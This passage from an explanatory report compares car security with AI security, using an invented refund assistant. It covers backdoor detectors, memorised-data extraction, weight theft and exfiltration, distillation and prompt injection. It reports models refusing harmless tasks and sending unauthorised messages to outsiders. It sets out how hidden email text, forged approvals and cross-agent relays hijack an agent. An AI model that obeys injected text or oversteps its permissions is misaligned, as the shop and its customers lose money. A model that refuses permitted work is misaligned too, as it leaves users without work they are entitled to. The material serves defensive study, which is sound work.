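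Other detectors check each input while the model is running. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports false alarms on 5.2 to 7.6 percent of harmless inputs to clean models. The paper covers only diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. If a detector for the refund assistant had the same error rate and the shop received 10,000 emails a day, it would raise at least 520 false alarms daily. If an attacker sent five emails with the trigger, fewer than 1 percent of that day's alarms would be genuine, even if the detector caught all five. However, when attackers in the study trained a model to hide the signal that the detector measures, the backdoor disappeared too.

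According to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), defences that work after training generally need access to the model's internals and a small set of clean data. The AI company has access to the internals and the shop may have the clean data, so neither can apply these defences well alone. Hu and colleagues consider checking what an agent is about to do more practical than guaranteeing clean data. For the refund assistant, this means checking payments before it makes them.

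### The Volkswagen leak

Training data can also harm the people it describes. In December 2024, the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that Cariad, Volkswagen's software company, had left data on about 800,000 electric Volkswagens, Audis, Seats and Škodas exposed in cloud storage. For about 460,000 of the cars, the data included locations precise enough to show where the owners lived, worked and spent the night. A whistleblower had alerted the Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers, which informed Cariad before the story appeared.

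The attackers would have had a simple route into the storage, because a copy of an internal program's memory was accessible over the internet and contained the keys. No car malfunctioned, and nobody had to break into one. ISO/SAE 21434 would not have helped much, since it does not cover back-end servers.

Cariad said it used the data to improve batteries and charging. A model of battery ageing needs temperatures, charging times and perhaps the region's climate, but not the exact place where a car is parked. If Cariad had rounded the locations to the nearest 10 kilometres before storing them, the same mistake would have revealed far less. The shop can similarly replace names, addresses and order numbers with placeholders before it sends its old emails to the AI company, and the assistant can still learn from them when to pay a refund.

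### Personal data in a model's weights

Cariad could stop the leak by closing off the storage, but a language model can reveal personal data even when its training files are secure, because it may have memorised some of them. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the next word of each text more probable, and the surest way to do this for a customer's address is to memorise it.

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated large amounts of text with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and picked out 1,800 passages that looked memorised. Of these, 604 were copied from the training data, and some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses. A few had appeared in only one document. Larger versions of the model memorised more. In 2023, researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. The model eventually drifted into other text, some of which was training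 data. They extracted over 10,000 memorised passages for about 200 dollars. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to behave like an assistant, which hid the memorised text from ordinary users but did not remove it.

Removing duplicates helps, because models memorise repeated text much more readily. Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in one record, and let *M* be the training procedure, which involves some randomness. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible models,

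P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*).

With ε = 0.1, including a customer's email makes any outcome at most about 1.11 times as likely, so nobody can learn much about that email from the model. In practice, developers add random noise and limit how much each record can change the weights, which usually gives a slightly weaker guarantee. The noise makes the model less accurate, especially when ε is small.

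This limits the influence of every record, but it can't be relied on to stop poisoning that uses many records, because the limits multiply. For 250 records the factor is e^(250 × 0.1) = e²⁵, or about 72 billion, which is too large to guarantee any protection.

### Why deleting the record is not enough

European law gives people the right, with some exceptions, to have a company erase their personal data. If a customer asks the shop to do this, the shop deletes the emails and the AI company deletes its copies, but the assistant's weights don't change.

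Removing one email from an average would be easy. If a shop knows the average length of 1,000 emails, it can subtract one email's length from the total and divide by 999. Training does not work like that. At each step *t*, the software changes the weights *w* according to

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − η∇*L*(*w*ₜ, *x*ₜ),

where *x*ₜ is the training example, *L* measures the model's error on it, ∇*L* is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η is the size of the step. The company could in theory store the change that the customer's email caused and subtract it later. But every later change depended on the weights at that moment, which the email had already altered. Its influence has spread through the rest of the training.

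The only sure method is to retrain the model without the email. This is feasible for the refund assistant because the company can go back to the model as it was before fine-tuning and repeat only that step. It could collect deletion requests and do this once a month. If the personal data were in the original web text, the company would have to repeat pretraining, which can cost many millions of dollars.

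Methods that take less work try to make a model "unlearn" particular texts through a little extra training. The model often stops repeating the text but retains traces of it, and researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten material with further fine-tuning. A filter that blocks the customer's address in replies takes even less work. It protects the customer from other users of the assistant, but not from a thief who copies the weights and runs them without the filter.

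### Recorded drives and text from the web

A carmaker that records its own training data knows which car, camera and driver produced each recording. Its contract with a labelling company can require the company to vet staff and keep logs, and the carmaker can send someone to check. It can also inspect all the data, since one person spending ten seconds on each image could view all 52,000 traffic-sign images in about 145 hours. Reading the 260 billion tokens in Souly's largest experiment would take one person around 1,500 years without a break.

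| | Drives recorded by a carmaker | The shop's old emails | Text from the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates it | Employees and test cars | Customers and staff | Anyone |
| Can the developer refuse a source? | Yes | Partly | Yes, but new ones appear constantly |
| Can someone check the content? | Yes, against the scene or a map | Yes, against order records | Only for a small part |
| Who can fix an error at the source? | The carmaker | The shop | Usually only the owner of the page |

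The carmaker's advantage shrinks when it collects data from customers' cars, because it no longer chooses the routes. Someone could put stickers on road signs that thousands of cars pass and record. The advantage is also limited when a carmaker starts from existing weights, as with the truck model in Hawkins's example, because the new model also depends on whatever data those weights were trained on.

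Developers who train AI on web pages could gain some control over the data by being more selective. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments, giving less weight to pages on which anyone can post, and comparing older and newer copies of a page to spot recent additions. Removing comments seems an easy choice, since only 3.4 percent of the pages had any. An attacker could set up websites instead, but that takes more money and effort than posting comments, and a developer who finds one poisoned page can exclude the whole site.

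## Protecting model weights from theft

Unlike poisoning, theft doesn't change the model. If someone copies the refund assistant's weights, every hash still matches, every signature is still valid, and the assistant keeps answering emails. The only protection is to keep the weights secret. Carmakers' practices are less useful here because a car's most important secrets are small and replaceable.

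### What a carmaker keeps secret

Annex 5 of UN Regulation No. 155 lists three things that attackers may extract from a vehicle: cryptographic keys, proprietary software and the owner's personal data. The keys matter most, because a thief with the right one can sign a malicious update or start someone else's car. Keeping the software secret mainly protects the maker's engineering work from competitors. It also slows attackers who are looking for bugs, but only until one of them takes a control unit apart.

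A carmaker can usually repair the damage after a leak. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, mentions that Toyota accidentally exposed a secret key on the code-sharing site GitHub. A company can replace an exposed key so that the old one no longer works. If leaked firmware reveals a bug, the carmaker can patch it over the air. If the secret is built into a chip, the carmaker may have to recall the cars and replace the part. These remedies work because a stolen key is useful only as long as some car or server accepts it.

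Carmakers can fix many security flaws with a new key, patch or recall, but these remedies cannot undo a leak of personal data. Cariad could close its cloud storage but not retrieve any copies that someone had already made. The same remedies cannot stop someone from using stolen model weights, because the thief can run the model on their own computers and needs nothing more from the company that trained it. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to selected researchers, and someone soon posted them online, a leak that RAND describes as irreversible.

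The thief also avoids most of the cost. RAND cites a reported $78 million for training GPT-4, while running such a model costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. And the thief can run the model without the company's filters, logs or account bans.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 ways to steal weights. They include guessing passwords, bribery, armed break-ins and using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full control of a device. RAND also defined five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker it should stop.

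| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, access logs |
| 2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and the company's own staff | Access only through software that makes copying hard, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
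| 4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the controls of the levels below it. The scale resembles ASIL, but an ASIL depends on how much harm a malfunction could do, while RAND's levels depend only on the attacker. The company has to decide for itself who would want its model. An intelligence agency would have little interest in the refund assistant's information about sofa returns, but it might want the general model the assistant is built on.

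The experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2 but disagreed on the higher levels. Some thought level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5. The benchmarks for levels 4 and 5 are therefore informed opinion, and evidence to test them will remain scarce because most state operations never become public.

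### What companies and regulators have adopted

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which include more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. This roughly matches RAND's level 3. Anthropic reserves the right to remove the protections if it finds that a model doesn't need them. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses RAND's scale and recommends levels from 2 to 4, depending on what the model can do. Developers of the most capable models who sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) commit to stating which attackers their security should stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders.

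*Security*, a May 2025 talk by a leader of the SL5 Task Force, mentions that some model weights were still on researchers' laptops, which even security level 2 rules out.

The task force is a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. In its first draft of requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. They concentrate on buildings, chips and staff vetting because a company cannot add these quickly. They also concede that private vetting may not be good enough without government help. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, from the American think tank IFP, proposes a national programme to reach that level.

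A model protected at level 5 could not serve customers, because the draft allows no connection between the protected network and the outside world. The model could still do research for its developer. Thiergart and colleagues accept this limit because they expect the most valuable models to be used mainly to automate AI research inside the company. RAND thought that serving customers at level 5 would need further research.

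### Fewer people, and two at a time

The easiest way to steal model weights may be through someone who already has access. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that one employee in 1,000 would sell the weights for enough money, and that an attacker can find out who. If 1,000 employees have access, the chance that at least one of them would sell is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. With 20 employees, it is about 2 percent. If every copy needs two people's approval, the attacker has to find two willing employees, and the chance falls to about 26 percent with 1,000 employees and 0.02 percent with 20.

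RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to a model's weights. Some insisted that a company must reduce the number to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. Software can ease the conflict by letting researchers run experiments on a model without being able to copy its files. Very few people should still be able to copy them directly.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing two-person approval through either a workflow or cryptography. In a simple cryptographic version, the company encrypts the weights with a key *k* and generates a random number *a* of the same length as the key. One person holds *a* and the other holds *b* = *k* ⊕ *a*, where ⊕ gives a 1 wherever the two numbers' bits differ and a 0 elsewhere. Neither number alone reveals anything about the key, but combining them recovers it, because *a* ⊕ *b* = *k*. A workflow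 is more convenient, but an administrator who controls the software might bypass it. Neither method helps if the second person approves every request without checking it, or if an old copy of the weights remains on a forgotten disk.

Anthropic requires two-party authorization for access to the model weights themselves. The servers that answer customers need other protection, because two people cannot approve every request.

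### Keeping weights encrypted outside the chip

A company can encrypt weights on a disk, but an accelerator (a GPU or similar chip) has to calculate with unencrypted weights. Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted everywhere else. The accelerator receives the key only after it passes remote attestation. It blocks the host computer from reading its memory, decrypts the weights inside, and encrypts its results before the host can see them. An intruder who takes over the host's operating system finds only encrypted data.

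The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly recommended this as the next step, although the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024 and still has gaps. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on a protected area of the host's processor to isolate their memory, and that chipmakers' threat models exclude physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations into one that leaks data.

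*CloakLM* (2026) addresses the theft of weights that stay in accelerator memory for long periods on someone else's hardware, such as a cloud provider's. Other customers of the same provider might reach that memory, or someone might tap the wiring between chips. The proposed defence scatters the weights across the memory in a scrambled order, so that a raw copy is hard to reassemble. This seems a useful extra obstacle, but it presumably fails if the thief also steals the record of where the weights are stored.

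### Limits on outgoing data

A thief who has reached the weights still has to get them out of the building. A one-terabyte model contains 8 × 10¹² bits. If the hardware lets only one megabit per second leave the servers, the transfer takes

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 8 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 93 days.

This estimate assumes that the thief uses the entire connection, which would leave no room for customers' replies and attract attention. A thief who used only a tenth of the connection would need two and a half years. The limit works even if nobody detects the intruder. Carmakers cannot protect their keys this way, because a 256-bit key would pass through the same connection in about a quarter of a millisecond.

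Anthropic introduced its own limits in 2025 and describes them as preliminary. Thiergart and colleagues want the limit built into hardware, and they would forbid direct network connections between the protected areas at different sites. Larger amounts of data would have to be moved on encrypted disks. These restrictions could rule out training one model across several data centres, which the draft lists as an open problem.

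If the thief stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, the model is a quarter of the size and the theft takes 23 days instead of 93. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) treats compression as a serious threat for this reason.

Popular services also need a faster connection. At 50 tokens per second and 4 bytes per token, a reply uses 1,600 bits per second, so one megabit per second supports 625 replies at a time. A service that writes 100,000 replies at once needs 160 megabits per second, and at that rate a thief could take a terabyte in 14 hours. Output limits therefore suit a research cluster much better than a public chatbot, which may explain why RAND's experts disagreed so sharply about them. Some called the limits incredibly useful, while others called them both ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

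A company can narrow the gap by compressing replies before they leave, or by moving the software that handles images to separate machines so that the text servers can keep a low limit on outgoing data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) adds a rule that every outgoing message must match an incoming request. An intruder could still hide pieces of the weights in replies that look ordinary, so the paper also proposes checking the replies themselves.

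Such a limit does not protect training methods and other design knowledge, which an employee can sometimes pass on in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to cover this knowledge.

### Distillation

A rival can also acquire some of a model's abilities without going near the weights. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the output of a "teacher". A competitor of the AI company could send the refund assistant 10,000 invented emails, record the replies, and train its own model to give the same ones. For a prompt *x* and the teacher's reply *y*₁, *y*₂, …, training reduces

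*L* = −Σ ln *q*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *q* is the probability that the student gives to each token of the reply. This is ordinary training, with the teacher's text in place of human text. If the service also reveals how probable it considered other tokens, the student learns more from each reply.

Storage controls do not prevent distillation, in which someone trains a "student" model on another model's replies, because the company sells those replies to its customers. The student also has its own weights, so comparing hashes of the two models' weights would not reveal the copying.

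Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of distillation attacks on its Claude models. It reports over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

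Simple limits on account usage or bandwidth would not have helped. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could reach. If the replies averaged 1,000 tokens, they came to 64 gigabytes, which would pass through the one-megabit connection in six days. Anthropic instead looks for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of near-identical prompts that all exercise the same narrow skill. It also shares information with other companies, checks certain kinds of account more strictly, and is working on ways to make replies less useful for training.

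This account comes from Anthropic, which uses it to argue for export controls on chips. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much they improved the rivals' models. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fortune*, places the accusations in a long debate over what counts as fraud and what is standard practice. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a common and legitimate technique when companies apply it to their own models. Carmakers routinely buy and take apart competitors' cars, and few people call that theft, but the fake accounts are harder to defend.

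### Publishing the weights on purpose

Some developers let anyone download their models' weights, which leaves nothing to steal. RAND sees no value in guarding individual copies of such a model, although signatures are still useful.

Critics object that developers give up most later safeguards when they publish a model's weights. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the security researcher Justin Cappos calls the safeguards in such models "effectively meaningless" because users can remove them. Developers also can't see what people do with the model or ban those who misuse it. They can publish a corrected version, but users don't have to install it.

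In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, published a letter asking policymakers not to ban open weights. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that openness helps people find and fix flaws. Hugging Face needed models for its own defence that month, after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. According to CBS News, the safeguards on closed models misclassified its analysis of the break-in as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open models.

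Cappos is right about users who want to do harm, but the shop has no reason to strip the safeguards from its own assistant. If it ran an open model on its own server, its customers' emails would stay in-house and nobody could change the model without the shop's knowledge. A program that checks every refund against the order works equally well with an open or a closed model. Publishing a model removes the protection against misuse by the person running it, which matters little for refunds but a great deal for a model that could help someone make a weapon. Developers have good reason to delay publishing their most capable models because they can never withdraw them afterward.

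Waiting helps only until someone else publishes a comparable model. Moonshot releases its Kimi models openly and claims that the latest, Kimi K3, beats some leading closed models at certain tasks. If Moonshot copied abilities from Claude, as Anthropic alleges, anyone may already be able to download them. The EU code of practice exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is already public.

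## Authenticating messages and the problem of prompt injection

Signing software and guarding model weights do not stop a system from acting on a false message. A car's control units constantly exchange short messages, and the refund assistant reads emails from strangers all day. Carmakers have a good method for checking who sent a message, but the assistant also needs protection from harmful messages whose senders are who they claim to be.

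### Why a car accepts forged messages

Control units communicate mainly over a shared pair of wires called a Controller Area Network (CAN) bus, which Bosch introduced in 1986. Any unit can transmit when the bus is idle, and all the others receive the message. A message, or frame, consists mainly of an identifier, up to eight bytes of data and a checksum. The identifier also sets the frame's priority. If two units start transmitting at the same moment, each compares the bits it sends with the bits on the wires, where a 0 overrides a 1. A unit that sends a 1 but reads a 0 stops, so the frame with the lowest identifier gets through undamaged.

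The identifier describes the content of a frame, such as brake pressure. The frame has no field for its sender, and its checksum protects only against noise. By convention only one unit uses each identifier, but nothing on the bus enforces this. An attacker who takes over the entertainment system can therefore send frames with the brake controller's identifier, and the receivers cannot distinguish these from genuine frames.

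*SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"; Serag, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 150 papers on the security of CAN, which Bosch designed for cars with no outside connections. In these papers, researchers used fabricated messages to control engines, brakes and steering. They got onto the bus through phone apps, mobile data connections and wireless adapters in the diagnostic port, or by reaching the wiring behind a bumper or headlight.

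### Secure Onboard Communication

The usual remedy is Secure Onboard Communication (SecOC), which adds a message authentication code like the one that protected Alice's message to Bob. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024), from a partnership of carmakers and suppliers, sets out the steps. The sender and the receivers share a secret key *k*. For each message, the sender computes

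code = CMAC(*k*, identifier ‖ data ‖ counter),

where ‖ joins the parts together, CMAC is a type of authentication code, and the counter goes up with every message. The sender transmits the data, the last few bits of the counter and the first few bits of the code. The receiver works out the full counter, computes the code itself and discards the message if the two codes differ.

The counter prevents an attacker from replaying a recorded, genuine "brake hard" message on the motorway. Suppose the last message had counter 1,000 and the sender transmits only the counter's last four bits, which give its remainder after division by 16. The next message carries a 9, so the receiver reconstructs the counter as 1,001. If the message carries an 11 instead, the receiver treats two messages as lost and uses 1,003. A replayed copy of message 1,000 carries an 8, which the receiver reconstructs as 1,016,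 so the code does not match.

A CAN frame holds only 64 bits of data, so the authentication code has to be short. One of AUTOSAR's standard profiles uses a 24-bit code and an 8-bit counter, and the profile meant for CAN uses a 28-bit code and a 4-bit counter. Both leave 32 bits for the message itself.

A random guess at a 24-bit code has a 1 in 2²⁴ chance of being right, or about 1 in 16.8 million. NIST, the American standards institute, considers 64 bits or more enough to protect against guessing.

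| Length of the code | Chance that one guess is right | Average time to a success at 1,000 guesses per second |
|---|---|---|
| 24 bits | 1 in 16.8 million | 4.7 hours |
| 28 bits | 1 in 268 million | 3.1 days |
| 64 bits | 1 in 18 billion billion | 585 million years |

The receiver's settings can shorten these times. If the receiver tries four possible counter values before rejecting a message, each guess has four chances to match, and the time falls from 4.7 hours to 1.2. The specification also allows an override that accepts messages after a failed check.

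A 24-bit authentication code still seems adequate for a brake pressure reading, because the next genuine reading soon replaces a forged one and a car can issue an alert after a few thousand failed checks. It is less suitable for a command such as unlocking the doors, which an attacker needs to forge only once.

The shared key is a more serious weakness. An attacker who takes over one unit that holds it can impersonate all the others. Digital signatures would solve this, but the receiver needs the whole signature, and a 2,048-bit RSA signature would fill 32 CAN frames. With a separate key for each pair of units, the brake controller would have to send the same reading several times. Another proposal in the review gives a central monitor a different key for each unit. When the monitor finds a wrong code, it sends an error signal before the frame ends, and every receiver discards the frame.

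### Attacks that authentication does not stop

Of the 150 papers, 107 propose defences. Serag and colleagues count 88 that mainly protect integrity, 19 that protect confidentiality and only 5 that protect availability (some papers count more than once). Effective defences exist for four of the six integrity attacks that are easiest to reproduce, but for none of the four comparable attacks on availability.

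An authentication code does not stop attacks that block messages, because the attacker does not need anyone to accept a message. The attacker can flood the bus with frames of the highest priority, which prevents other units from transmitting. An attacker can also exploit the safety feature that disconnects a broken unit so that it cannot disturb the rest. Each failed transmission adds 8 to a unit's error counter, and the unit disconnects itself when the counter exceeds 255. By spoiling 32 of the brake controller's transmissions in a row, an attacker can make a healthy controller disconnect.

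Replacing CAN would not solve these problems. The review traces the missing defences to three causes: managing keys on a shared medium, the cost of isolating a malicious unit, and the difficulty of judging whether a message is plausible. None of these is unique to CAN, although four of the undefended attacks exploit features that are. The team also analysed two possible successors and found that their security extensions protect against outsiders but not against a compromised unit that holds the key. One successor, an automotive form of Ethernet, also lacks the error signal that a monitor can use to destroy forged frames. The team based these comparisons on the standards and did not try the attacks on the newer networks.

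The third cause matters most for AI. If an attacker takes over the brake controller, the false readings it sends have valid authentication codes. A receiver can detect them only by comparing them with other evidence, such as wheel speeds and pedal position.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model has much the same weakness as a CAN bus. The refund assistant's serving software joins the shop's standing instructions, the refund policy and the customer's email into one sequence of tokens, and the model computes its reply from the whole sequence. Special markers show where each part begins, much as an identifier labels a CAN frame. The model learned in training to give the shop's part more weight, but it processes every part by the same rules. *Caging the Agents* (2026) therefore calls prompt injection a structural feature of such agents rather than a fixable bug.

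Suppose a customer has bought goods for 2,000 euros over the past year and kept them all. The customer emails a complaint about a phone case and adds the white text from the earlier example, an instruction to refund every order. The mail software converts the email to plain text, which removes the colour, so the hidden sentence looks like the rest. The serving software places the email after the shop's instructions, and the model produces a refund command for each past order. The payment software confirms that the assistant's credential is genuine and issues the refunds.

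Nobody stole a password or altered a file, and every authentication check gave the correct result. The shop could have limited the loss by giving the assistant fewer permissions, but the model would still have followed the wrong person's instructions.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes injected instructions from harmful data that contains no instruction. An example of the second is an email in which a customer falsely claims that a parcel never arrived. A filter that removed every instruction from the email would not remove the false claim.

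### Why an authentication code is not enough

Mail providers already sign outgoing messages, so the shop can check that an email came from the domain it names. This makes it harder for an outsider to pose as the shop's manager. But the customer with the phone case sent their email from a real account, so its signature is valid.

This customer resembles the compromised brake controller, which sends false messages that pass authentication. But an attacker targeting the car must first break into a unit that holds a key, whereas the shop accepts messages from anyone.

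A false brake reading can make another control unit calculate the wrong result, but that unit still runs the same program, whereas an injected instruction changes which steps the assistant takes. A CAN message can change what steps a control unit takes only through a bug, for instance when a message in several parts is longer than announced and overwrites the receiver's memory. A software patch can fix such a bug, but no patch can fix prompt injection in the same way, because the assistant has to act on what customers write.

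*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes et al., 2025) argues that following new instructions found during a task is often part of an AI agent's job. For example, an agent asked to summarise a software problem may read that the problem depends on a second one and look that up too. The paper compares agents to web browsers, which run code from every page they open. A browser tracks which address each piece of code came from and restricts the code accordingly, but agents usually lack reliable information about where an instruction came from.

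### Training models to rank instructions

AI companies train models to prioritize the owner's instructions over the user's, and both over text from outside sources. This training requires no changes to the rest of the system, but it only makes attacks less likely to succeed. If each malicious email had an independent 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who sent 200 would have an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

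Training against familiar attacks can also make a model worse at other decisions. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails to an assistant that could send replies. The emails in each pair differed in one clause. One email claimed the assistant already had permission to reply, and the other made an ordinary request or mentioned that an automatic reply would be fine. In half the tests, the user had asked only for a summary, so the assistant should have sent nothing.

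An ordinary Llama 3.3 model replied to 54.0 percent of the emails that claimed permission, while SecAlign, a version trained to resist prompt injection, replied to 88.2 percent. Neither model sent anything in response to 4,300 more conventional injections written by people. But when the user asked for a warning about suspicious emails, the ordinary model flagged 89.8 percent of them and SecAlign only 54.6 percent. SecAlign may have learned to ignore the wording of typical attacks rather than to work out what the user had authorised. The comparison covers one older model, so it does not show that newer training methods have the same fault.

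### Detectors

A detector is a separate, usually smaller model that examines incoming text and blocks anything that looks like an injection. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tried two detectors from Meta on the same emails. They measured how often a detector gave a higher score to a random email that claims permission than to a random neutral one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59.

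The test was hard for the detectors because they look for phrases typical of attacks, and these emails had none. A detector that sees only the email also has no information about what the user authorised. At the shop, a detector would probably catch crude hidden commands but miss a polite claim that "your colleague promised me a refund", so it is useful as one layer of defence among several, but not as the only one.

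### Separating control from data

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, uses two models and an interpreter to defend against prompt injection without relying on a model to recognise the attack. The privileged model receives only the owner's request and writes a program to carry it out. The quarantined model processes untrusted text but has no tools. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, records where each value came from and checks security policies before each tool call.

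For the refund assistant, the program might be:

1. Have the quarantined model extract the order number and the reason for the complaint from the email.
2. Look up the order and check that it belongs to the sender.
3. If tracking data show that the parcel was late or lost, pay the recorded price to the card used for the order.
4. Otherwise, pass the email to an employee.

Hidden text can still make the quarantined model return the wrong order number or a false reason. But it cannot add a fifth step that refunds everything else, because the program was complete before either model processed the email. The interpreter's records do a similar job to SecOC's codes because they reliably identify each value's origin, and text in an email cannot change them.

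*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in a standard test, with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found a larger loss in performance. It tested five models as teams of agents, in which one agent delegates work to specialists for email, banking or travel, and made 949 attempts to inject instructions in each configuration.

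| Model | Successful attacks without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With CaMeL extended to the whole team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The two newest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, resisted almost every attack even without CaMeL, so their built-in defences have clearly improved against known attacks. However, the team warns that stronger attacks, adapted to the target, have succeeded against every leading model in a large public competition. Fable 5 also refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because they resembled a security test. Flash Lite completed only 28 percent of harmless tasks and probably failed at many of the attackers' tasks too, so its low figure is not evidence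 of good security either.

In a separate test with 112 industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the program was fixed before the agent had seen any data. If a sensor reading shows that another check is needed, an ordinary agent adds it, but a CaMeL agent can take only the steps already in its program. This limit would affect the refund assistant less, because most refund requests follow a few patterns and employees can handle the rest.

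The attacks that got past CaMeL all crossed from one agent to another. In one demonstration, a user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The database contained an injected instruction to email the data to an outsider. The agent that read the database and the coordinating agent both treated this text as untrusted. But the coordinating agent then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and followed the injected instruction. The same failure would occur in a car if its gateway attached its own valid authentication code to an unchecked message from the internet.

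Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore give each request two channels, one for instructions and one for data, and the interpreter keeps anything from a tool out of the instruction channel. This stopped the remaining attacks and lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average. The zeros in the last column are a strong result, but with 949 attempts, the true rate of successful attacks could be as high as 0.4 percent. The interpreter can also miss some indirect ways untrusted data affect a value. One member of the team, Ilia Shumailov, also helped design CaMeL.

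### Will agents always be vulnerable?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that even perfect separation would still leave an agent to work out whether the claims in a message are true. They give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. Removing instructions from the email does not establish whether the approval is real, and an agent that ignores all such statements will also ignore genuine approvals.

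Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, to an agent's actions. In this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the sender, the receiver, the person the information is about, the type of information and the conditions under which it flows. An attacker can make an inappropriate action seem appropriate by falsifying any of these five, for example by forging the sender or inventing an approval.

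They then prove that a trade-off is unavoidable when the agent can't check whether evidence is real. If a situation in which an action is appropriate looks identical to one in which an attacker has faked the evidence, the agent must act with the same probability *p* in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the honest request with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates add to 1, so reducing one increases the other.

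Suppose customers write to the shop claiming that an employee promised them a refund by phone, and the shop keeps no record of calls. If 95 of 100 such customers are honest and the average refund is 40 euros, paying all of them costs 200 euros in undeserved refunds. That is probably better than turning away 95 honest people. If the refunds were for 2,000-euro sofas, the same policy would cost 10,000 euros, and the shop would do better to start recording what its employees promise.

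Such a record removes the problem for this claim because the two situations no longer look identical. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof does not show that indistinguishable situations always exist, since that depends on what an agent can verify. They expect unverifiable claims to become more common as agents work with less supervision, because an attacker can invent new claims faster than anyone can build checks for them. This forecast is plausible for a general office assistant, but it is not part of the proof.

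Their most striking experiment supports a narrower conclusion than their paper's title suggests. A language model rewrote its emails to an assistant up to 15 times, using feedback on what had worked. It eventually got the assistant to send an unauthorised reply in 96.7 percent of cases, compared with 0.67 percent for the original emails. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user. Authentication is good at stopping this kind of forgery. If the assistant accepted approvals only from the shop's own system, where employees have to log in, a forged message quoted in an email would have no effect.

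Some failures occurred without an attacker. In another experiment, a colleague's message asked the assistant to do a permitted task and also to write to an outsider, which it was not allowed to do. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65 percent of cases and GPT-5.4 in 34 percent. After the user explicitly stated that outside messages needed approval, the figures fell to 12 percent and zero. A clear rule is an easy way to reduce such failures, but only if the user anticipates the situation.

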